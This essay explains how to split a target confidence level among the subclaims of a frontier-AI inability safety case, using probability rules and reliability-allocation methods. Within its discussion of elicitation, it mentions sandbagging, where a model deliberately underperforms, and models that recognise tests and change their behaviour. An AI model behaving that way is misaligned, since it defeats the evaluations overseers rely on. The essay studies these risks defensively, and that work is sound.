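# Dividing a target confidence level among the subclaims of an AI inability argument

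## What does it mean to be 95% confident that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building. Since 2024, researchers and developers have been adapting it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Many of the resulting safety cases rest on an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. The argument depends on several subclaims that must all be true. Anyone who wants to be 95% sure of the conclusion must therefore be more than 95% sure of nearly every subclaim, and must decide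 how to divide the remaining 5% of doubt among them. Engineers use the term apportionment for dividing a target for the whole into targets for the parts.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like saying that the robber is an infant, who could not steal the diamond even if nobody guarded it. Someone could instead argue that the robber is in jail (control) or firmly law-abiding (trustworthiness), or rely on the word of a security service (deference). Clymer and colleagues think that inability arguments can be strong and practical but will stop working as models improve, since a model able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

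*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what a model can do after training it. A design document therefore can't establish that the model lacks a capability. Developers have to test the model, and it can fail a test for reasons other than inability.

### From a broad claim to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks as a tree of claims. The top claim, C1.1, is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it. C2.1 is that the system, even without safeguards, would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting. C2.2 is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, meaning attacks unlike any known so far.

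The tree also contains sideclaims, which state the conditions under which the subclaims support the claim above them. The sideclaim at this level, that conventional and novel attacks together cover every possible attack, is true by definition, but most of the others are open to doubt.

Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has imagined, so Goemans and colleagues support C2.2 with monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. These are ways to respond to danger and are hardly evidence of inability. Feakins and colleagues also object that the template attaches evidence directly to C2.2 with no argument in between. The inability argument itself is under C2.1.

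It starts from a risk model, which combines a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In the template's main illustration, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure using the AI system. The worry is that the system could raise this person's ability to that of a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years in the profession. Developers should look first at the easiest such scenarios, because a model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a harder one.

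Evaluators then choose proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous activity. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant has to break into a target system and find a hidden string of characters. One suite covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. Each suite has a score threshold, which evaluators ideally set by giving the same tasks to people of known skill. The claim at the bottom of the tree is that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline, which evaluators can settle by checking the test record.

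Each step down the argument replaces a claim that matters with one that is easier to check, and each replacement depends on a sideclaim. The sideclaims are that the developer chose the right risk models and adequate proxy tasks, and that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. For example, governments may keep serious attack methods secret, so that no developer can list them, and a company eager to release its model may pick tasks on which the model does badly.

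The template treats every claim as either true or false. Its conclusion concedes that developers will in practice be more confident of some claims than of others, and suggests attaching probabilities to the claims and carrying them up the tree. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) likewise expects a developer to explain how confident it is in each claim.

### What the 95% measures

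Confidence here is an assessor's degree of belief that a claim is true, written as a probability. Doubt is 1 minus confidence. An assessor with confidence 0.95 in C1.1 should consider a bet on it at 19 to 1 fair and, if well calibrated, will be wrong about one in twenty such claims. The target is the confidence a decision-maker requires in the top claim before acting on it. A target of 0.95 leaves a doubt budget of 0.05 for all the subclaims together. How high to set the target depends mainly on how bad the harm would be.

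The 95% confidence level is easy to confuse with a probability of harm, because safety claims often include one. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a developer who defines unacceptable risk as a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% over the deployment period as a possible threshold for catastrophe. Both figures describe the system and its surroundings, whereas the confidence level is how likely it is that the developer's claim about them is correct, for example that the yearly risk really is below 10⁻⁷.

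Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference between a claim and confidence in it with a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow. If his past forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, he can add that he is 95% confident. That figure measures the reliability of his forecasting and the reasoning behind it, whatever weather he predicts. The analogy is imperfect because the forecaster has a long record to count, while safety cases for frontier AI are only a few years old, so their 95% has to come largely from judgement.

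Given the same evidence, a stronger claim warrants less confidence. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can make a very strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, and accept lower confidence in it. Or the developer can claim only that the chance of damage above some amount is below some percentage, and be more confident. The method they apply, Assurance 2.0, allows both kinds of claim. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), distinguishes claims that contain a numeric estimate, where confidence reflects uncertainty about that quantity, from absolute claims, where confidence is a separate subjective probability that the claim is true. Goemans and colleagues chose a claim without a number because they judged that nobody could yet reliably evaluate quantitative risk thresholds for frontier AI.

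Confidence in a claim matters even when the claimed probability is tiny. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor is 95% confident that the yearly probability of catastrophe is below 10⁻⁷, but thinks it is about 1 in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. The 5% chance of error then contributes 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. That is 500 times the claimed limit, so nearly all the expected risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

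A statistical confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in a single test, which is usually a small part of an assessor's doubt. Suppose a model attempts one proxy task 50 times and fails every time. The standard calculation gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 5.8% on its success rate. The 95% describes the procedure. If evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times, bounds calculated this way would lie above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. With 5,000 straight failures, the bound falls to about 0.06%, but the extra runs don't show whether a better prompt would have worked or whether the task resembles a real attack.

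### An example with five subclaims

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer wants to release a model and argues that it lacks a dangerous cyber capability. The decision-maker has set a target confidence of 0.95. The argument has five subclaims, and an assessor has given each a starting confidence.

| | Subclaim | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The threat scenarios considered cover the real ones | 0.90 | 0.10 |
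| B | Failing the proxy tasks implies being unable to do the real ones | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| C | Elicitation was adequate | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| D | Measured scores lie below the threshold | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| E | Later tools or fine-tuning will not restore the capability | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The list closely follows the standard structure of an inability argument in Clymer and colleagues. Several of these statements are sideclaims in the template of Goemans and colleagues, but the example treats them the same as subclaims because a false sideclaim damages the argument just as much.

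The argument needs all five subclaims. The model scored below the threshold (D), and the evaluators had brought out its full ability (C), so it cannot do the proxy tasks. A model that cannot do those tasks cannot carry out the attacks in the listed scenarios either (B). Those scenarios cover the real ones (A), so the model cannot carry out the attacks that matter. Nothing that happens after release will change this (E).

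Without A, the developer has shown only that the model can't cause harm in the ways somebody thought of. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams, the people who look for ways to misuse a system, will inevitably miss some. The developer therefore has to argue that its red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the people who would use them, which requires some idea of who those people are and how hard they would try.

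B connects performance on the test to performance in the real world. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's inability argument about stealth in its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model does not robustly reach top human level on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks that level of stealth in deployment. The drop from moderate to weak support reflects the doubt about B. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) raises the same problem for experiments with human users, where performance on safe substitute tasks does not always predict what people do in real decisions.

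Elicitation (C) is the effort to make a model show its full capability in a test, using better prompts, software tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). If the effort was too weak, a low score reflects the evaluators' skill more than the model's. Clymer and colleagues list several ways even fine-tuning can fail, such as too few examples or examples of a method that doesn't suit the model. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for an inability argument about stealth. The table lists the possibility that a model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour as still open, with a rating of "high".

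D is the one subclaim that evaluators can read more or less directly from their results. Barrett and colleagues note that a claim of this type can follow deductively from the evidence, so an assessor may give it a confidence of 1. The example gives it 0.995, leaving 0.005 for mistakes in running or scoring the test. That figure assumes a firm threshold. The same table of defeaters includes a comparison with noisy human baselines that reverses on two of five tasks, and an assessor could not justify 0.995 with such a baseline.

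The last link, E, is about time, because a developer tests the model as it stands, while users will have it for months or years and will build software around it. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for some additional training. Once the model passes those limits, the developer has to write a new safety case. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety, for instance by testing easier versions of the tasks to see how far below the dangerous level the model is.

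The argument works only if all five subclaims hold, but its conclusion could be true even if one fails. If C is false because the evaluators were careless, the model may still lack the capability, and releasing it may still be harmless, but the test no longer gives a reason to think so. The confidence calculated from the five numbers is therefore only the confidence this argument supports, and an assessor with other grounds for believing the model harmless could reasonably be more confident.

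An assessor can work up from the subclaims or down from the target. Working up means combining the confidence that the evidence supports in each subclaim into a confidence in the top claim, which suits a reviewer with a finished safety case. For A to E, the result is about 0.69 if the subclaims are independent, well short of 0.95. Working down means calculating how confident one would have to be in each subclaim to reach the target, which a developer can do before running any tests.

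Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence in both directions for a fragment of the C2.2 branch, the claim that a developer would detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. They assigned illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the three claims that rest on evidence, and further values to the sideclaims. Combining these gave a confidence of about 0.2 in the fragment's top claim, using the more generous of two methods. Starting instead from a target of 95%, they found that each of the seven components would need a confidence of about 99.3%, which they expected to be extremely difficult to reach for any claim in the fragment.

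## How sure must each subclaim be for the whole argument to reach its target?

If the allowed doubt is split equally among the example's five subclaims, an assessor has to be about 99% sure of each one to be 95% sure of the conclusion. The product rule and the sum of doubts give nearly the same figure. The product rule multiplies the confidences together and is exact when the subclaims are independent. The sum of doubts adds up the doubts to give a lower limit on the overall confidence, however the subclaims are related. Both rules are for arguments that need all their subclaims, as the argument from A to E does.

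### Multiplying confidences

Write P(A) for the assessor's confidence in A. The confidence that A and B are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where P(B given A) is the confidence the assessor would have in B after learning that A is true. This equation, the chain rule of probability, holds for any two claims. If learning that A is true would not change the assessor's confidence in B, the two claims are independent and P(B given A) is simply P(B). The confidence in both is then 0.90 × 0.92, or 0.828.

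To bring in C, the assessor treats "A and B" as a single claim and repeats the step. For n subclaims with confidences c₁ to cₙ, the product rule is

overall confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Multiplying the confidence levels requires the subclaims to be independent, so learning that one or more of them are true must not change the confidence in the rest. The product for A to E is 0.689, so the assessor is only 69% sure of the whole argument despite being at least 88% sure of each subclaim.

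*Assurance 2.0* describes the same effect in words, for assessors who prefer them to numbers. It suggests that 15 to 25 claims held with "high" confidence should combine to "medium" confidence. That is about right if "high" means 0.97, since multiplying the confidence in twenty such claims gives 0.54.

The subclaims of an inability argument are unlikely to be strictly independent. Evaluators who know little about real attacks may both overlook threat scenarios (A) and choose unrepresentative proxy tasks (B), so learning that A is true should make an assessor somewhat more confident of B. Suppose the overall doubts about A and B stay at 0.10 and 0.08, but B is false in 40% of the cases where A is false. Both claims are then false with probability 0.04, and both are true with probability 1 − 0.10 − 0.08 + 0.04, or 0.86. The product rule assumes independence and gives 0.828, which is too low.

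An assessor can avoid the problem by judging each subclaim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. For example, they can ask how sure they are that the proxy tasks represent the scenarios, assuming the scenarios are right. By the chain rule, the product of these confidences is exact even if the subclaims aren't independent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example with three subclaims whose separate confidences are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.612. The second confidence rises to 0.89 once the first subclaim is taken as true, and the third rises to 0.95 once the first two are, so the product becomes 0.761. A safety case should state which kind of confidence it lists, because readers can't tell from the numbers alone.

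### Adding doubts

Counting shows why the second rule holds. Suppose the assessor considers 1,000 situations equally likely given the evidence. A is false in 100 of them, B in 80, C in 120, D in 5 and E in 50. These add up to 355, so at most 355 situations contain a false subclaim, and all five subclaims are true in at least 645. The overall confidence is therefore at least 0.645.

For n subclaims with doubts d₁ to dₙ, the sum of doubts is

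overall doubt ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

and the overall confidence is at least 1 minus that sum. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the limit would be negative, and the assessor uses 0 instead. In terms of confidences, the limit is c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1), which for the example is 4.645 − 4. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, probability theorists know this expression as the Fréchet lower bound for an intersection, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet.

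| Subclaims included | Product of confidences | Sum of doubts | Lower limit on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| A, B | 0.828 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| A, B, C | 0.729 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.725 | 0.305 | 0.695 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.689 | 0.355 | 0.645 |

The number of situations with a false subclaim is exactly 355 only if the doubts are mutually exclusive, meaning that no situation has two false subclaims. Independent doubts overlap. If A and B are independent, B is false in 8% of the 100 situations where A is false, so the sum counts those 8 situations twice.

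The sum of the doubts equals the overall doubt when the doubts are mutually exclusive, and the lower limit holds however the doubts are related. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that the sum is exact when the doubts are mutually independent, and later that the limit depends on the subclaims being independent. The mistake doesn't change their numbers, but it would mislead anyone choosing between the rules, because the main advantage of the sum of doubts is that it works without assuming independence.

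At the opposite extreme, the doubts overlap completely, so every situation with a false subclaim is among the 120 in which C is false, and all five subclaims are true in the other 880. The five confidences are therefore compatible with any overall confidence from 0.645 to 0.88. If the subclaims are independent, the overall confidence is 0.689, near the bottom of that range. Even 0.88 is short of the 0.95 target, so the developer can't reach the target by arguing about how the subclaims depend on each other and needs better evidence for the subclaims themselves.

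Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 and proposed both rules for it, but they no longer recommend either for general use. Both rules give very low values for the top claim in a large argument, and neither takes account of why an argument has several subclaims. Other rules apply when, for example, two subclaims are separate grounds for the same conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby still multiply confidences when each subclaim builds on the earlier ones and the conclusion requires all of them, as in the argument from A to E.

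### From the target back to the subclaims

A developer who is planning tests needs to run the calculation backwards. The simplest plan gives every subclaim the same confidence c. Under the product rule, cⁿ has to equal the target T, so

c = T^(1/n)

which is the n-th root of the target. Under the sum of doubts, each subclaim gets an equal part of the doubt budget, so the permitted doubt is

d = (1 − T)/n

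For five subclaims and a target of 0.95, the product rule requires a confidence of 98.98% in each subclaim, because the fifth root of 0.95 is 0.9898. The sum of doubts allows each subclaim a doubt of 0.05/5, or 0.01, so each needs 99%. The next table gives the confidence each subclaim needs, in per cent, with the product rule first and the sum of doubts second.

| Number of subclaims | Target 90% | Target 95% | Target 99% | Target 99.9% |
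|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.55 / 96.67 | 98.30 / 98.33 | 99.666 / 99.667 | 99.967 / 99.967 |
| 5 | 97.91 / 98.00 | 98.98 / 99.00 | 99.799 / 99.800 | 99.980 / 99.980 |
| 7 | 98.51 / 98.57 | 99.27 / 99.29 | 99.857 / 99.857 | 99.986 / 99.986 |
| 20 | 99.47 / 99.50 | 99.74 / 99.75 | 99.950 / 99.950 | 99.995 / 99.995 |

At a target of 95%, going from 3 subclaims to 20 reduces the permitted doubt about each from roughly 1.7% to 0.25%. Raising the target from 95% to 99.9% has a larger effect, dividing every permitted doubt by fifty. With 20 subclaims, an assessor could then be wrong about each one at most once in 20,000 times.

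The two rules agree so closely because they differ only by products of doubts. For two subclaims,

(1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) = 1 − d₁ − d₂ + d₁d₂

and the sum of doubts leaves out the last term. When both doubts are 0.01, that term is 0.0001. Five subclaims form ten pairs, so the gap is about 0.001, and five confidences of 0.99 multiply to 0.951 where the sum of doubts gives 0.950. In general the gap is never more than half the square of the doubt budget, however many subclaims share it. For a budget of 0.05 that is 0.00125. With the starting confidences of the example, where the doubts add up to 0.355, the gap is much wider, at 0.044.

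*Assurance 2.0* describes the sum of doubts as often highly conservative, which is fair for doubts as large as the example's starting ones. When setting targets, though, the sum gives an overall confidence only about a tenth of a percentage point below the product rule's. If the doubts overlap strongly, the true confidence could be higher than either rule gives. For example, if five doubts of 0.01 coincided completely, the overall confidence would be 0.99. But a developer would need evidence of that overlap before relying on it, so the sum of doubts is the safer basis for a plan.

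### Giving subclaims different shares

The advantage of an equal split is that it keeps the highest confidence required of any subclaim as low as possible. If all five confidences were below 0.9898, their product would be below the 0.95 target, so at least one must be 0.9898 or higher. Barrett and colleagues chose an equal split for this reason.

The drawback of an equal split is that some subclaims are harder to support than others. D's doubt is already only 0.005, and an equal split would allow it 0.01, twice what it needs. The developer can instead leave D at 0.005 and divide the remaining 0.045 among the other four. Any shares that add up to 0.05 will meet the target. In the split below, C gets the largest share, on the guess that doubts about elicitation will be the hardest to remove.

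| Subclaim | Starting doubt | Equal share | Unequal share | Confidence needed with the unequal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (scenarios) | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.988 |
| B (proxy tasks) | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| C (elicitation) | 0.120 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.985 |
| D (scores) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| E (later changes) | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| Total | 0.355 | 0.050 | 0.050 | |

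The product of the last column is 0.951, so this split also meets the target under the product rule, but it doesn't make the task much easier. Although C gets the largest share, the developer still has to cut the doubt about it to an eighth of its starting value, and has to do the same for B. The shares in the table are guesses, and reliability engineers have developed more systematic ways of choosing them.

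Each subclaim needs a confidence of at least 0.95, the target for the whole argument, and a subclaim at exactly 0.95 leaves no room for doubt about the others. E starts at 0.95, so if the developer did no further work on it, the other four subclaims would have to be certain. A, B and C start below 0.95, so the argument can't reach its target unless confidence in all three rises.

### Splitting the budget down a tree

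Real safety cases have several levels, and the budget has to pass down through them. The five subclaims can form a small tree that looks more like the template of Goemans and colleagues. The top claim is that the model cannot carry out the attacks that matter, now or after release. It rests on an intermediate subclaim, that the model as tested cannot carry out the attacks in the listed scenarios, and on two sideclaims. Sideclaim A is that those scenarios cover the real ones, and sideclaim E is that nothing later restores the capability. The intermediate subclaim rests on D, the measured scores, with B and C as sideclaims.

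Suppose the developer divides the budget of 0.05 equally at each level. The three claims directly below the top claim are A, E and the intermediate subclaim, so each gets about 0.0167. The developer then divides the intermediate subclaim's share among B, C and D, which get about 0.0056 each. The developer now needs 98.3% confidence in A and E but 99.4% in B, C and D.

The five statements are the same as before, and the doubts still add up to 0.05. B and C, which both started with large doubts, now need more than the 99% confidence required in the flat list only because they are lower in the tree. An equal split at every level therefore makes the required confidence depend on how the writer arranged the argument. The developer can correct for this by giving the intermediate subclaim 0.03, enough for three shares of 0.01. A and E then also get 0.01 each, the same as in an equal split of the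 flat list.

However the developer divides the doubt, the total stays within its limit as long as the shares assigned to each claim's supports add up to no more than that claim's own share. The developer also has to give every sideclaim a share, because a sideclaim without one is treated as certain. If the developer divided the 0.05 between D and the intermediate step's other supports and forgot A, the sum would look right but leave out A's doubt of 0.10.

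### A worked case with seven elements

In the fragment that Barrett and colleagues worked through, the seven-day limit for detecting a novel attack and taking the system offline is supported by three subclaims, whose time limits add up to seven days. The subclaims are that incident monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, that a revision protocol updates the safety case within five days of detection, and that the company takes the system offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

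The three subclaims are linked to the conclusion by a sideclaim that the activities follow one another without delay. Each subclaim also rests on a piece of evidence and a sideclaim about that evidence. For the last subclaim, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency shutdown protocol, and the sideclaim is that the test represents real conditions. The fragment therefore has seven elements that need a confidence level, and the table shows an illustrative value for each.

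| Part of the argument | Claim given its evidence | Sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revise within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Activities follow without delay | | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The doubts about the seven elements add up to 1.5. Subtracting this from 1 gives a lower limit of −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0. A limit of 0 only means that these confidences don't guarantee any minimum confidence in the conclusion. Multiplying the values in the last column gives 0.174.

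Three different values for this product have been published. Barrett and colleagues give 0.2 (0.174 rounded to one digit) in their main calculation and 0.17 in a later table. Bloomfield and Rushby recalculated the example and give 21.772%. They multiplied only 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 and left out the 0.8 for the sideclaim that joins the three, though they add that confidence in any sideclaim must also be multiplied in. Including the 0.8 brings their figure to 0.174 as well.

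The two papers also differ on whether multiplying the subclaims' probabilities is appropriate here. Barrett and colleagues doubt that the three subclaims are independent, since the same budget and staff may serve all three activities. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that independence is unnecessary, because each subclaim is worded to assume that the previous step succeeded. The chain rule then applies and the product is exact. This is correct given the wording, but the probabilities must be estimated under the same assumptions. Someone estimating the chance of a timely shutdown has to assume that detection and revision have already succeeded, and account for what that success implies about the company's staff and budget.

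The 99.3% that each element would need for 95% overall comes from giving all seven the same confidence p. The sum of doubts requires

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 0.99286

and the product rule requires

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.99270

The highest value in the table is 0.9. Raising it to 0.993 would mean cutting the doubt from 0.1 to 0.007, and for detection within one day the doubt would have to fall from 0.4 to 0.007. Barrett and colleagues add that the fragment is a small part of a full safety case, so each subclaim would need even higher confidence, and that 95% may be too low a target for high-risk systems.

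They also raise an objection to both rules. Because every additional claim adds some doubt, a more thorough safety case, with more of its assumptions written out, tends to end up with lower confidence than a careless one. This is partly because the careless case contains the same doubts but counts them as zero, just as leaving out one sideclaim turned 0.174 into 0.218. But an assessor can also penalise thoroughness by mistake. If a developer splits B into two narrower claims that together amount to the original, and the assessor gives each the old confidence of 0.92, the product drops to 0.85. The assessor has to estimate the new claims afresh, since narrower claims are usually easier to support, and two confidences of 0.96 would bring the product back to 0.92.

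Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier remedy was to let assessors raise the calculated value by hand to reflect the benefit of smaller, better-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues consider such adjustments ad hoc and hard to reproduce. Estimating confidence in each new claim is also subjective, but it gives reviewers a specific number to dispute.

Writing out the sideclaims of the running example in the same way also raises the confidence it requires. If each of the five subclaims rests on a piece of evidence and a sideclaim about that evidence, and one more sideclaim joins the five subclaims to the conclusion, the argument has eleven elements. Under the sum of doubts, an equal split allows each element a doubt of about 0.0045 instead of 0.01, so each needs about 99.5% confidence instead of 99%.

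## How do reliability engineers divide a system target among components?

Reliability engineers have several standard schemes for dividing a system's target among its components. The schemes differ most in whether they require further improvement from components that are already good. All of them can be applied to the argument from A to E, because it needs every one of its subclaims, just as some machines need every one of their parts.

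The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) explains why engineers need a way to divide a system target among components. If a customer requires a truck to average 1,000 hours between failures, the transmission's designers still don't know how reliable the transmission has to be. Similarly, a confidence target of 0.95 for an inability argument doesn't tell the people running the elicitation how confident they need to be in their own subclaim.

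### Series systems and equal shares

The reliability of a component is the probability that it works for a stated period under stated conditions. A series system fails if any component fails. If the components fail independently, the product rule applies, with their reliabilities R₁ to Rₙ in place of confidences. The Department of Defense traces the rule to the German team that built the V-1 missile in the Second World War. Engineers sometimes call it Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser. In an inability argument, a subclaim corresponds to a component, and a false subclaim to a failed component.

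A planner needs the product of the component reliabilities to be at least the target, R*. Infinitely many combinations satisfy that condition, and each allocation scheme is a rule for picking one.

Equal apportionment is the equal split calculated earlier for the running example, where it requires 98.98% confidence in every subclaim. The Department of Defense considers this method reasonable when engineers know only the number of subsystems, because its targets don't depend on how hard they are to reach.

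### ARINC: shares in proportion to present failure rates

ReliaSoft's *ARINC Allocation Model* attributes this scheme to ARINC Research Corporation, a subsidiary of Aeronautical Radio, Inc. The scheme divides the system's target failure rate among its components. A component with a constant failure rate λ fails on average λ times per hour of operation and survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). Multiplying such probabilities adds their exponents, so the failure rates of components in a series system add up.

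The scheme assumes a series system with constant failure rates, in which every component operates for the whole mission. Engineers first estimate each component's present failure rate λᵢ. They divide it by the total to get a weight, and the component's allowance is that weight times λ*, the highest failure rate permitted for the system:

λᵢ* = λ* × λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λₙ)

The Department of Defense gives the example of a system that must survive 20 hours with probability 0.90 and has three subsystems, with 0.003, 0.001 and 0.004 failures per hour. These rates add up to 0.008, but the target permits only about 0.005. Each subsystem is allowed the same share of the new total as it has of the present one. The shares are 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, so the allowances are 0.001875, 0.000625 and 0.0025 failures per hour. Every subsystem must therefore cut its failure rate by 37.5%, including the second, which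 was already the most reliable.

A subclaim has no operating hours, but its doubt can stand in for λt because the probability of failure is almost equal to λt when both are small. The five doubts in the example add up to 0.355 and the doubt budget is 0.05, so the ARINC analogue multiplies each doubt by 0.05/0.355, or about 0.141. This reduces the doubt about C from 0.12 to 0.0169 (98.31% confidence) and the doubt about D from 0.005 to 0.0007 (99.93% confidence). Using −ln c for a confidence of c would be more exact, because a reliability of c means λt = −ln c. This lowers C's confidence only slightly, to 98.26%, and leaves D's at 99.93%.

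### AGREE: complexity and importance

Designers of new equipment often have no failure rates to start from. The AGREE scheme uses a count of parts instead. Its name comes from the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment, a US defence committee of the 1950s. ReliaSoft's *AGREE Allocation Model* gives its assumptions as a series arrangement and exponential failure distributions, the same as constant failure rates. Each component has a number of sub-elements nᵢ, which measures its complexity, and an importance factor wᵢ, the probability that the system fails if the component does. If all the components run for the whole mission, component i needs a reliability of

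Rᵢ = 1 − (1 − (R*)^(nᵢ/N)) / wᵢ

where N is the total number of sub-elements. When every importance factor is 1, this reduces to (R*)^(nᵢ/N), and a component with twice as many sub-elements may fail about twice as often.

Reliability Analytics' *Reliability Allocation* has an example with four modules of 20 parts each and a target reliability of 0.9 for a four-hour mission. Each module needs a mean time between failures of 152 hours. If only a tenth of the third module's failures would stop the system, its importance factor is 0.1 and its requirement drops to 13 hours. It then fails with probability 0.26 but stops the system with probability 0.026, the same as each of the other modules. If the importance factor is right, the system still works with probability 0.9. Varuvel and Pruno (2018), in *Reliability allocation technique for complex system of systems*, object that this method, known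 as AGREE, misses its target whenever an importance factor is below 1. The product of the four module reliabilities does miss it, at 0.684, but that product counts every failure of the third module as a system failure.

In the argument from A to E, every importance factor is 1 because the argument depends on every subclaim. An assessor could use the number of separate assumptions behind each subclaim as its complexity count. Suppose these are 4 for A, 4 for B, 6 for C, 1 for D and 5 for E. The required confidence is then 0.95^(6/20), or 98.5%, for C and 99.7% for D.

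Setting C's importance factor to 0.5, on the grounds that half of all poorly elicited models are harmless anyway, would lower C's requirement to 96.9%. But nothing in the argument supports that claim about models in general, so the developer would have to defend it like any other subclaim.

The counts are also a problem because a writer can split one assumption into three. PTC's *AGREE Allocation Method Calculations* recommends the method for systems with three levels and warns that it may fit badly when some branches are deep and others shallow. The cyber template of Goemans and colleagues is uneven in this way, with a deep branch under C2.1 and a shallow one under C2.2.

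### Feasibility of objectives: expert scores

The feasibility-of-objectives technique relies on engineers' ratings and, according to ReliaSoft's *Feasibility of Objectives Allocation Model*, needs no detailed failure history. Engineers rate each subsystem from 1 to 10 on its intricacy, how undeveloped its technology is, how long it operates during the mission and how harsh its environment is. They multiply the four ratings, then divide each subsystem's product by the sum of all the products to get its share of the permitted failure rate.

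The Department of Defense applies this method to a system with six subsystems that must survive 120 hours with probability 0.90, which permits 878 failures per million hours. The guidance subsystem is rated 10, 10, 5 and 5. These ratings multiply to 2,500, and the products for all six subsystems add up to 7,720, so guidance is allowed 284 of the 878 failures. The structure has a product of 640 and is allowed 73. Engineers can also set the ratings by group vote, for example with the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds.

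Intricacy and undeveloped technology are the easiest factors to apply to subclaims. Suppose assessors rate subclaims A, B, C, D and E at 5, 5, 6, 2 and 5 for intricacy, and at 8, 7, 8, 1 and 5 for how undeveloped the methods of gathering evidence are. Multiplying each subclaim's two ratings gives 40, 35, 48, 2 and 25, which total 150. C gets 48/150 of the 0.05 doubt budget, or 0.016, and D gets 2/150, or 0.0007. Rating D's methods 2 instead of 1 would almost double its allowance, and it is hard to see what measurement would show which rating was right.

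### Albert's minimum-effort method

None of these schemes calculates how much work the improvements would take. A. Albert of Stanford University did so in a technical report of November 1958, and a 1962 textbook by David Lloyd and Myron Lipow gave his result without a proof. Dobó and Szajcz (1965) proved the same result from slightly different assumptions in *A megbízhatóság növelésének egy optimális elosztásáról*, a Hungarian paper on the best way to share out an increase in reliability.

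One method starts with an effort function M(x, y), the effort needed to raise a component's reliability from x to y. It assumes that every component has the same effort function, that the effort is positive and finite as long as y is below 1, and that raising the reliability in two stages takes the same total effort as doing it in one. It also assumes that a fixed improvement, say 0.01, never takes less effort as the starting reliability rises.

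Suppose a plan raises two components to reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.99. Their product is 0.9702, and two components at about 0.985 have the same product. Bringing both to 0.985 means raising the first target by slightly less than 0.005 and lowering the second by slightly more. Each step takes at least as much effort on the higher component, so the change saves more effort than it adds. Any plan that improves two components to different levels therefore wastes effort. The plan that takes the least effort brings all the components it improves to one common level and doesn't touch the ones already above it.

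To find that level, the planner orders the components from least to most reliable and calculates, for each j,

rⱼ = (R* / (Rⱼ₊₁ × … × Rₙ))^(1/j)

which is the level the j weakest components would need if the rest stayed as they are. For j = n there are no others, so the denominator is 1. The planner then takes the largest j for which the j-th component is still below rⱼ.

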